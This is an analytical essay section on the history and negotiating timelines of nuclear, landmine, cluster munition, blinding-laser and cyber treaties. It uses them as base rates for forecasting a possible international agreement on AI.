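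In the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether a test ban could be verified. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Talks on a complete ban opened on 31 October, and the three powers stopped testing while they negotiated.

The talks stalled over underground tests that instruments could not reliably tell from earthquakes. The United States at first wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites 20 times a year. By late 1962 it regarded eight to ten visits as enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961 and then hinted at two or three again. Although the remaining gap was small, Khrushchev had a reason to keep inspectors out altogether. He wrote in his memoirs that they would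 have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position." New American data added to the delay by wrongly suggesting that the Geneva scientists had badly understated how hard it was to identify underground tests. The talks were also set back when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane about two weeks before a May 1960 summit at which the leaders might have settled the terms, and again when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

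On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev stopped insisting on a complete test ban and was willing to accept one covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, because it avoided the issue of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States had suggested a similar ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a text on 25 July. The Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force on 10 October, after the US Senate had approved it by 80 votes to 19, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

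The ten days of the Moscow talks are therefore useless for forecasting how long a treaty takes. The negotiation had taken four years and nine months from October 1958, and nine years had passed since India's proposal. The last step was quick because the parties gave up the part that needed inspectors. Negotiators made the same concession in the biological convention eight years later, with lasting effects. France and China wanted to go on testing and refused to sign. The superpowers moved their tests underground and made them routine. The Geneva talks of 1958 to 1962 are best counted as another failed attempt at the complete ban that states finally adopted in 1996, and the Moscow treaty as a fairly fast success with a smaller aim.

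### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, introduced a UN resolution every year from 1958 to 1961 to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. The National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war* notes that the US State Department called the idea "potentially dangerous" and looked for ways to oppose it. Both superpowers voted for a modified version in December 1961. Some accounts date the effort from 1959, when the General Assembly first formally discussed the subject.

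Another four years passed before either superpower submitted a draft treaty. Washington wanted to give its European allies, especially West Germany, a share in a joint nuclear fleet called the Multilateral Force. Moscow would not accept any arrangement that brought German officers closer to the bomb. After letting the fleet plan lapse, the United States submitted a draft on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union followed on 24 September, according to a chronology by International Information Programs. Serious drafting began only in 1967. Negotiators then lost about a year to a dispute over whether inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could check plants in Western Europe, which already had its own inspection system. The General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968 with 95 votes in favour. Governments began signing on 1 July, and the treaty entered into force on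 5 March 1970.

The treaty divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Because the date is fixed, no other state can ever qualify. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In exchange, they get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament.

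That promise has no deadline and was added late. The joint draft that the superpowers submitted in August 1967 had no article on disarmament, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Mexico and other non-aligned states pressed for one over the following months. The superpowers, which controlled the text, agreed that nobody else should have the bomb but did not intend to give up their own, so they froze the number of accepted nuclear states and let those states keep their weapons.

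Many governments resented this. Italian officials complained of "second-class status", and Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* recalls that Argentina's diplomats spoke of "the disarmament of the disarmed". Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, would not give up the option of a bomb with China to the north and Pakistan next door. Most governments joined anyway. The initial term was only 25 years, a member could withdraw, and a state without a bomb gained something if its neighbours promised not to build one. The treaty could also take effect without the reluctant states, once it had been ratified by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which kept the official copies, and by 40 other states. France and China stayed out until 1992. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, and it now has 191 members.

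*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 studies that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. A simpler explanation for much of the same evidence is that a freeze favours whoever is ahead when it begins. A freeze in 1946 would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb. By 1968 it had thousands, and the same kind of rule protected its position. The superpowers could proceed without the states that lost by the freeze in 1968.

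### Outlawing the bomb, and its ingredients

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty by banning possession outright, much as Gromyko had proposed in 1946. The General Assembly authorised the talks in December 2016, and 122 states adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017, after about four weeks of meetings between March and July. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, after its fiftieth ratification.

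No nuclear-armed state helped negotiate the 2017 treaty, and none has joined. The drafting was quick because the countries taking part had no warheads to dismantle. Supporters hope the treaty will make nuclear weapons harder to justify. Bennett considers building such norms perhaps the most important function of an arms control treaty, but excludes weapons of mass destruction from that judgement and lists nuclear treaties without the major nuclear powers among the cases of mixed success. A forecaster interested in treaties that bind the key states should not count this one as a success.

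The other effort was a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. President Clinton proposed it in 1993, and in March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed a mandate to negotiate it. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998. For most of the following decade members could not agree on a programme of work, partly because China and Russia wanted parallel talks on weapons in space. Since 2009 Pakistan has been the main opponent, arguing that a halt to production would lock in India's larger stock. Here again a state that was behind refused a freeze. The 1995 mandate left open whether the treaty should cover existing stocks, which is Pakistan's main concern.

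More than 31 years after the mandate, there is no negotiated text. The Conference took less than three years to get from mandate to adoption on the test ban, which suggests that agreeing on a mandate is not always the hard part.

### Ten states in 61 years

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own four years later, in August 1949. Britain followed in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964, 19 years after the first American test.

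Dates after that are less certain because the states were secretive. Israel has never acknowledged its weapons. According to an account on the American history site Bunk, it crossed the nuclear threshold in 1967, but the National Security Archive lists it among the states that developed weapons after the 1968 treaty. India exploded a device in 1974 and called it peaceful. South Africa built its first around 1979. Pakistan could probably assemble a bomb by the late 1980s but did not test one until 1998. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a weapon in October 2006 and became the tenth state to build one, 61 years after the first.

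Ten states have built nuclear weapons, but no more than nine have ever had them at the same time. Nine have them today. The tenth, South Africa, dismantled its six finished bombs around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were left with thousands of Soviet warheads on their territory. Counting these countries would put the tenth holder in 1991 and make North Korea the thirteenth. They are better left out, because Moscow kept the launch codes. All three had sent the warheads to Russia by the end of 1996.

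| Counting rule | Second holder | Fifth holder | Tenth holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that have ever built the weapon | 1949 (4 years) | 1964 (19 years) | 2006 (61 years) |
| States that had it at the same time | 1949 | 1964 | Never |
| As in the first row, plus inherited Soviet arsenals | 1949 | 1964 | 1991 (46 years) |

Under the first rule, four new holders appeared in the first 19 years, about one every five years, and five more in the following 42 years, about one every eight. No state has joined them in the 20 years since. The number of weapons grew much faster than the number of holders. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stock at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959, and only two states joined the list in that period.

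### The bottleneck

Nuclear weapons spread slowly mainly because fissile material is hard to make. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and weapon designers usually want about 90%. Uranium's isotopes are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them repeatedly by a tiny difference in mass. The alternative is plutonium, which takes a reactor to produce and a chemical plant to extract from highly radioactive fuel. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or eight kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. More than four fifths of the money for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, went to the sites that made these materials, and about 4% went to the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the weapons. The Hiroshima bomb was simple enough that the Americans dropped it without first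 testing the design.

Baruch's speech gave an early estimate of how much time the bottleneck adds. A country starting from nothing might need several years to produce a bomb, but one that seized a working plant from the international authority could do it in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Most of the difference is the time needed to build the plant. That is why Baruch called control of raw materials a keystone of the plan, and why inspectors today spend much of their effort accounting for kilograms of uranium and plutonium.

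A rule aimed at this stage is easier to enforce than one aimed at bomb designs, because the plants are large, few and expensive. But in 1968 a State Department analyst pointed out that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with everything in place to make bomb material, and then withdraw and build weapons quickly. Hatz found that several proposals for AI are attempts to find an equivalent choke point in the supply of advanced chips.

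### Kennedy's forecast

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a test ban. Kennedy (1963, *The President's News Conference*) answered that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

Six countries had nuclear weapons in 1970, counting Israel, and seven had them in 1975. Kennedy had expected six new nuclear states by 1970 and at least 11 by 1975, but there were only two by 1970 and three by 1975. Other forecasts of the time were similar. American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that up to 15 countries had reasons to acquire nuclear weapons. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts made since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic. One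 likely reason is that analysts listed the countries that could build a bomb and assumed that most of them would.

Kennedy's forecast, however, assumed there would be no test ban, and he got a partial one within months. If he was right that a ban would discourage new nuclear states, their low number is partly a result of the ban. When a warning prompts people to act, comparing the forecast with the outcome cannot show whether the forecast was wrong or the action worked.

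No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, and only North Korea has withdrawn, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That is a strong point in the treaty's favour, and the article explains that inspections reveal what other states are doing and make cheating riskier. But governments chose whether to join. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of a bomb, so the clean record among members partly reflects who signed. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty also cannot explain the first part of Kennedy's error, because when it entered into force in March 1970 there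 were already four fewer nuclear powers than he had feared.

The rival explanation is that most states capable of building nuclear weapons had better options. American allies such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American weapons, and a bomb of their own would have been expensive and might have ended the alliance. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security, treats American security commitments as one barrier to proliferation, alongside treaties and penalties such as sanctions. Etel Solingen, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive cites, puts more weight on domestic politics, above all what leaders needed to do to stay in power.

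A State Department paper of February 1966 surveyed the nuclear potential of a number of countries, including India, Israel, Japan, West Germany and Sweden. India and Israel, which had no American guarantee and did not join the treaty, built the bomb. Japan and West Germany had the guarantee and joined. Sweden was neutral, but it joined and gave up its weapons research without an ally's protection. In this small sample, treaty membership matches the outcome in all five cases and alliances match it in four. The comparison overstates the treaty's effect, however, because Israel had probably made its choice before there was a treaty to sign. Larger samples have not settled how much effect the treaty had either. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 quantitative studies and reports that their results vary.

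The most defensible reading is that cost and alliances kept the number of nuclear-armed states low in the 1960s, which made the treaty possible, and that the treaty then made it harder for governments to change their minds. This order matters for forecasting because nuclear weapons were already spreading slowly before there was a rule against their spread, which left time to agree on one.

### After New START

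New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The two governments had negotiated it in under a year and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, signed it on 8 April 2010. It took effect the following February and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Two parties with decades of earlier agreements to copy from can work quickly, so New START is a poor guide to how long open treaties among many states take.

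President Putin offered to keep to the central limits for another year. President Trump declined and said he wanted a wider agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. China is in the middle of a large build-up, and the state furthest behind has the least reason to accept limits now.

The last column of the table shows how many states had nuclear weapons when each treaty took effect and how many of those states the treaty bound.

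| Instrument | First proposal | Formal talks | Adoption | Entry into force | Nuclear-armed states bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | November 1945 | June 1946 | None; dead by early 1947 | None | None |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | October 1958 | July 1963 | October 1963 | 3 of 4 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | August 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 3 of 6 |
| Fissile material treaty | 1993 | Mandate March 1995; brief meetings in 1998 | None | None | None |
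| New START | 2009 | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011; expired February 2026 | 2 of 9 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1946 (Gromyko) | March 2017 | July 2017 | January 2021 | 0 of 9 |

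## The record for landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

In September 1995 the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Vienna to review it, working by consensus. In less than three weeks they agreed to ban lasers built to blind soldiers, which no army yet used in war. They argued until the following May about the convention's weak rules on anti-personnel mines, which armies had laid in dozens of countries. The result was so modest that the governments that wanted a ban on mines wrote their own treaty.

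A group of governments finished negotiating the landmine ban in under a year by working outside the UN's consensus-based talks, and a second group used the same method to ban cluster munitions a decade later. No other bans on widely used weapons have been agreed so quickly. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

### Blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, when lasers that could burn a retina at long range were becoming small enough for a soldier to carry. By 1995 the US Army had tested rifle-mounted lasers that could destroy eyes as well as sensors, and a Chinese company was offering its own model for sale. On 13 October 1995 the Vienna conference adopted Protocol IV, which bans the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998.

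The protocol required states to change very little. No army's plans depended on these lasers, so none had stocks to scrap. The ban covers only weapons designed to blind, so range-finders, target markers and anti-sensor lasers remain legal even if they blind someone by accident. It does not forbid states to make or store blinding weapons, so nobody had to discuss inspections. The Pentagon had resisted a ban for years, but renounced such weapons weeks before the vote.

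China joined the protocol in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009, and there has been no confirmed case since of an army using such a laser to blind enemy troops. Campaigners against autonomous weapons reasonably cite the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads, although the laser was already on sale when the ban came. It is less clear how much the ban prevented, because armies have many cheaper ways to disable a soldier and might have bought few of the lasers anyway.

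### The Ottawa process

Governments discussed limits on mines at expert conferences that the Red Cross held in 1974 and 1976. These talks led to a protocol to the 1980 convention. The protocol banned indiscriminate use and required armies to record the location of planned minefields, but it did not apply to civil wars or restrict production or trade.

In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines to seek a ban without exceptions. Sweden proposed a complete ban in 1994, during the preparations for the review conference. By then, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), UN agencies, the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross were moving towards the same position. But the conference needed every state to agree, and in May 1996 it adopted only tighter limits on the use of landmines.

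That October Canada invited sympathetic governments to a strategy conference in Ottawa. Fifty states attended, along with 24 observers. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, closed the meeting by asking the governments to come back in 14 months to sign a treaty, although there was no agreed text. Between February and June 1997 delegates worked on drafts in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels. The final conference opened in Oslo on 1 September and adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September. In December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa.

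The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Each party must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten. The treaty has no standing inspectorate. Parties report on their own compliance every year, and campaigners check the reports.

The Mine Ban Treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 ratifications. Global Rift quotes Canada's Library of Parliament as calling this the fastest entry into force of any multilateral arms treaty. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 entered into force faster, 11 weeks after it was initialled, but it needed only three ratifications.

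### Cluster munitions and the Oslo process

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller bomblets over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode and then act like mines. Sweden and several other states proposed a ban on anti-personnel versions in 1974, but the 1980 convention did not mention them. A 2003 protocol to the convention covered clearing unexploded munitions after a war but did not limit cluster munitions themselves.

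In the summer of 2006 Israel used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon. That November, a group of states asked the convention's review conference to open negotiations on a protocol. Several others refused, which blocked the proposal under the consensus rule. On the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start a separate process.

Forty-six states met in Oslo in February 2007 and endorsed a declaration that set the goal of a binding ban by the end of 2008. Conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. On 30 May 2008, in Dublin, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It entered into force on 1 August 2010, after 30 ratifications.

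Few people had expected the mine ban process to be repeated. UNIDIR's director, Patricia Lewis, called it unique and "unlikely to be duplicated" in the introduction to Borrie and Martin Randin's *Alternative Approaches in Multilateral Decision Making* (2005), which the institute published. The next year, Norway launched a similar process for cluster munitions.

### How the procedure worked

Governments had to accept the goal of a ban before they could take full part in the talks. Only states that had endorsed a draft declaration calling for a landmine ban could participate in the 1996 Ottawa meeting, and only those that signed a second declaration, in Brussels, could negotiate in Oslo. Other states could only observe. The cluster munitions process used declarations in Oslo and Wellington in the same way. Because delegates had already agreed to ban the weapon, they could spend their time on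 how to do it.

The organisers also set deadlines before there was a treaty text. Axworthy gave governments 14 months to agree on a landmine ban, and Norway gave them until the end of 2008 to agree on a cluster munitions treaty. Governments therefore had to decide early what they could accept, and ministers who had publicly promised to sign by the deadline had a reason to tell their diplomats to compromise.

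Two thirds of the states could adopt a provision over the objections of the rest. Neither conference held such a vote, but the rule gave holdouts less leverage. At the landmine talks in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes. Under consensus it could have blocked the text until it got them, but instead it left the talks a day before the treaty was adopted. The cluster munitions negotiators also avoided the UN practice of putting every disputed option in brackets, which had cluttered the test-ban draft. A core group of seven states, including Norway, wrote the drafts and revised them after each conference.

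In Dublin, campaigners could speak almost as freely as governments, but they could not propose text or vote on the treaty. Survivors of mine and cluster munition accidents spoke to delegates, and in Oslo the landmine campaign helped to defeat the American amendments. One American negotiator reportedly called the result "a free for all".

Human Rights Watch credits all four features, and the nuclear prohibition treaty of 2017 shared most of them. But Human Rights Watch wrote its report to persuade governments to move the autonomous weapons talks out of the consensus forum, and it looked only at three processes that succeeded. All three had a shared goal, a deadline and a voting rule, so they cannot show which of these matters most. The pledge probably mattered most, because it determined who negotiated.

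### The states that stayed out

The pledge sped up the talks by excluding the governments most likely to object. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a treaty with the membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be negotiated as fast as the Ottawa treaty. If the United States, Russia and China had been full participants, the talks would have gone much more like those of 1995.

The states that had not joined the treaty held most of the mines. Human Rights Watch (1999), presenting the first global survey of mines, estimated the world's stock at more than 250 million. China had an estimated 110 million and Russia 60 to 70 million, together roughly 70% of the total.

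The gap did not close over time, and most states that joined did so within about five years. International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 1999* (1999) reports that 135 states had signed or joined the mine treaty by the end of March 1999. Its membership peaked at 166 in 2025. For cluster munitions, Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) shows 86 ratifications by September 2015 and only 11 in the next decade.

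The Oslo treaty may also have prevented a wider one. In 2011 the parties to the 1980 convention tried to agree on a weaker cluster munitions protocol, which would have covered American, Russian and Chinese weapons. Many states that had joined the Oslo treaty opposed it, and the attempt failed. The Cluster Munition Coalition describes the draft as an effort to legitimise the weapon, while the draft's supporters saw it as a partial limit on most of the world's stocks.

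### How far the weapons had spread

Anti-personnel mines had already spread widely. At least ten states probably had them by the end of the Second World War. The 1999 survey counted 54 countries that had produced mines, 34 that had exported them and at least 108 that kept stocks. According to Multinational Monitor (1998), the United States exported 4.4 million mines to at least 34 countries between 1969 and 1992.

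The number of producers had fallen to 16 by 1999, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists 12, of which four appear to be active: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea. The other eight have not promised to stop for good. Parties to the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The World Economic Forum's *Two decades later and illegal landmines are still stockpiled* (2019) reported about 50 million left in the world, mostly in as many as 30 states outside the treaty. It put the pre-treaty stock at 160 million, well below the 1999 figure, so both totals are uncertain.

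Cluster munitions are more complicated and spread less widely. Germany and the Soviet Union both used early versions by 1943, but it is unclear when the fifth and tenth countries acquired them. At least 23 governments have used them since 1945, and 15 countries have supplied them to at least 60 others. Forty-two parties to the convention have destroyed their stocks, and 47 states outside it still had some in 2022, which suggests that close to 90 states have held the weapon at some point. About 34 have produced it. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 18 countries still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, with evidence of new production in nine.

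The bans on landmines and cluster munitions came decades after the tenth country had acquired each weapon. Both are disarmament treaties for weapons that were already common, so they provide little evidence about whether the same method could stop a new weapon from spreading.

### Do the bans affect states outside them?

Campaigners argue that a ban stigmatises a weapon even among states that do not join it. Their best evidence is that by 1999 every past exporter of landmines except Iraq, including states that had refused to sign the mine ban treaty, had at least announced that it no longer exported them. Most states outside the cluster munitions convention have never used the weapon, and many of them vote for the yearly UN resolution supporting the convention. In 2022 the United States brought its landmine policy close to the mine ban treaty's terms without joining.

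Sceptics reply that governments gave up what they no longer needed. The dates partly support them. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. The number of producers had already fallen from 54 to 16 two months after the treaty entered into force, and it has hardly changed in the 27 years since. The campaign may have caused some of that early decline, but the treaty's legal force cannot explain it.

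The norms against cluster munitions and landmines have held less well in war. At least 11 states outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions have used the weapons since 2010, including Iran, which used them repeatedly against Israel in 2026. Thailand voted for the UN resolution on cluster munitions in December 2024 and used them against Cambodia the following year. The United States made at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and 2024, and in late 2024 it announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Washington voted against the cluster munitions resolution for the first time. Israel has resumed producing cluster munitions under a contract with the Pentagon.

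However, Human Rights Watch (2026) knows of no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party to the convention since 2008. Most of these counts come from organisations that campaigned for the treaties, but they publish the discouraging figures too. The evidence suggests that a ban puts political pressure on countries outside the treaty to avoid a weapon while they have little need of it, but that this pressure has little effect once they are at war or arming a country that is.

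### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No state had left either treaty, or the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, until Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention took effect on 6 March 2025. Ten years earlier, Lithuania had been the lead co-sponsor of the first UN resolution supporting that convention. It gave notice of its withdrawal in September 2024. Its government cited Russia's wide use of cluster munitions in Ukraine and the need for "a full spectrum of defensive tools". It also complained that no other state in its region had followed its example by joining.

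Within a month, Lithuania and four neighbours had announced that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty as well. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. All five cited the "security situation in our region" (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, wants to be able to mine the country's eastern border within 48 hours, according to Counter-IED Report. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012 and now plans to acquire a million (Overton, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, 2026).

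Ukraine is also a party, but it could not leave the same way. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it must wait until the war is over. Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow.

Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, so the treaty still has 162 members. But the states that left are the ones most likely to need the weapon. Entry into force is therefore a weaker end point than it looks, because a treaty can lose important members on six months' notice.

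### Does a treaty without the main producers count?

Both treaties count as completed cases if a forecaster is asking when some binding ban will exist. The landmine ban was adopted three years after Sweden proposed it, or 23 years after the first talks on limits, and the cluster munitions ban took 34 years. If the forecaster is asking when a ban will bind the key states, both cases are still unfinished, after more than 32 years for landmines and more than 52 for cluster munitions.

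Which states matter most depends on the harm a treaty is meant to prevent. Mines did most of their damage in poor countries that had bought them abroad, and eight of the 12 biggest producers and exporters had signed by 1999, so the treaty reached a large part of that problem. But it did not cover about 70% of stockpiled mines. For a rule meant to limit a military advantage, stocks are the relevant measure, because a state that gives up a weapon cares most about whether its rivals have done the same.

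The best approach is to record each treaty as adopted, note separately whether the key states joined, and calculate the base rate with and without the treaties they didn't join. Counting the landmine and cluster munition bans only as successes would understate how long treaties take when great powers resist the rules. Leaving them out would hide the fact that willing states can write a binding treaty in about a year once they stop waiting for the others.

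| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 1994 for a ban (1974 for limits on use) | 1974 | 1986 |
| Formal talks | October 1996 | February 2007 | 1994, in an expert group |
| Adoption | 18 September 1997 | 30 May 2008 | 13 October 1995 |
| Formal talks to adoption | 11 months | 15 months | About a year |
| Entry into force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 | 30 July 1998 |
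| United States, Russia and China | None joined | None joined | All joined |
| Second holder | Before 1945 | By 1943 | By 1995 (prototypes) |
| Tenth holder | Probably by 1945 | Unclear, 1940s to 1970s | None known |
| Producers before the ban | 54 | About 34 | At least 2, with prototypes |
| Producers at the latest count | 12 (2025) | 18 (2026) | None known |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 | None |

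## The record for cyber operations and autonomous weapons

In November 2013, governments agreed to hold talks on autonomous weapons under the convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. UN talks on how states may use computers against each other go back to 1998. Neither has yet led to a treaty. Both cases deserve extra weight in a forecast about AI because most of what makes a hacking tool or a self-guided drone dangerous is software, which is far easier to copy, change or hide than a warhead or a tonne of mustard gas.

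Governments have written treaties against cybercrime, in which they promise to prosecute hackers and help each other do so, but they have written none that limits their own hacking.

### Two treaties on cybercrime

In 1997 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that drafts human rights and legal treaties, set up a committee of experts to write a convention on cybercrime. The United States, Canada and Japan took part, although they were not members of the Council. The Council adopted the Budapest Convention on 8 November 2001, about four and a half years after drafting began, and governments started signing it two weeks later. Parties must criminalise hacking and computer fraud and help each other obtain electronic evidence.

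The convention entered into force on 1 July 2004, after Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania had provided the five ratifications it needed. The United States ratified it two years later. Since 2004, 82 countries have joined, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, an explainer from the independent Russian news site Meduza. Russia helped to prepare the text but never signed it, because its officials thought that one article infringed on Russian sovereignty. Alexander Seger, a former secretary of the convention's committee, maintains that they misread the article.

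Russia then wrote a rival treaty. It presented a first draft in July 2016, at a forum for heads of security services in St Petersburg, and in October 2017 it gave the UN a text on "information crime". In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee that would draft a new convention. The United States and EU members voted against. The pandemic delayed the committee, which began work on the text in February 2022. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote on 24 December 2024.

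The Western governments that had opposed the project stayed in the talks and narrowed it. Russia had wanted it to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but the final convention mostly covers hacking, fraud and the sexual abuse of children online.

States began signing the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatures on 4 December 2026 but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. The United States has not signed. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists the three ratifying states in *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* as Qatar, in February 2026, and Azerbaijan and Vietnam, in April. Qatar's reservation exempts it from three articles, which cover child abuse material, the grooming of children and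 the sharing of intimate images without consent. Russia's government plans to send the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, also with reservations.

The cybercrime convention should reach its threshold of 40 ratifications sooner than its pace so far would imply, because parliaments need time to start and ratifications then tend to come faster. At three ratifications in 13 months, the fortieth would come almost 15 years after the signing ceremony. The UN convention on organised crime, which also needed 40, entered into force less than three years after its adoption in November 2000. To match it, the cybercrime convention would need 37 more ratifications by the summer of 2027.

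Governments are already arguing about a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes drafts from China and Russia that would revive much of what negotiators left out of the convention. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information with AI. Russia's list of offences includes extremism, public disorder and a catch-all clause for other harmful acts committed through computer systems. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone drafts new offences. The UN will hold a meeting on the protocol in January 2027.

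The UN committee took about two years and five months, from February 2022 to August 2024, to produce a global treaty text, which is quick by the standards of weapons treaties. It could borrow from the Budapest Convention and older UN crime treaties and, more importantly, no government had to give up anything it used itself. These treaties are a reasonable comparison for an agreement on crimes that people commit with AI, but a poor one for an agreement that limits what states or their leading companies may build.

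### Talks on state hacking since 1998

In 1998 Russia introduced a UN resolution on information technology and international security. The General Assembly adopted it that December without a vote. The resolution asked governments for their views on the threats, on how to define the basic terms, and on whether the world needed international principles.

The UN next convened a series of small expert groups, which worked by consensus. The first ended in 2005 without a report. The 2013 group agreed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. In 2015 another group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including that a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that repair its networks. The next group failed in 2017 in a dispute over how the law of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyber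 operations.

After 2018 the UN's cyber talks were split between an expert group, which the United States favoured, and a working group open to all states, which Russia had proposed. Both reported in 2021. A second open group finished in July 2025 by agreeing to create a permanent UN forum on the subject, to begin in 2026. In 2023 Russia and several allies submitted an outline of a binding convention, but the UN has never given any body a mandate to negotiate one.

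On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the voluntary norms on cyber operations. That same day, hackers cut the electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The norms gave other governments agreed language for condemning such attacks, but no state has suffered more than damage to its reputation for breaking them.

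### Why there is no treaty on state hacking

Governments disagree first about what a treaty should cover. Western governments talk about cybersecurity, which means protecting computers and networks from intrusion. Russia and China talk about information security, which also covers the content that networks carry, so a foreign news site or a protest campaign could count as a threat. The same dispute appears in the new drafts for the cybercrime protocol. Even if governments agreed to leave content out, they would still have to decide which code is a weapon. A spy copying files and a saboteur planning to wreck a power station can break in with the same tool, and the difference may not be clear until the damage is done.

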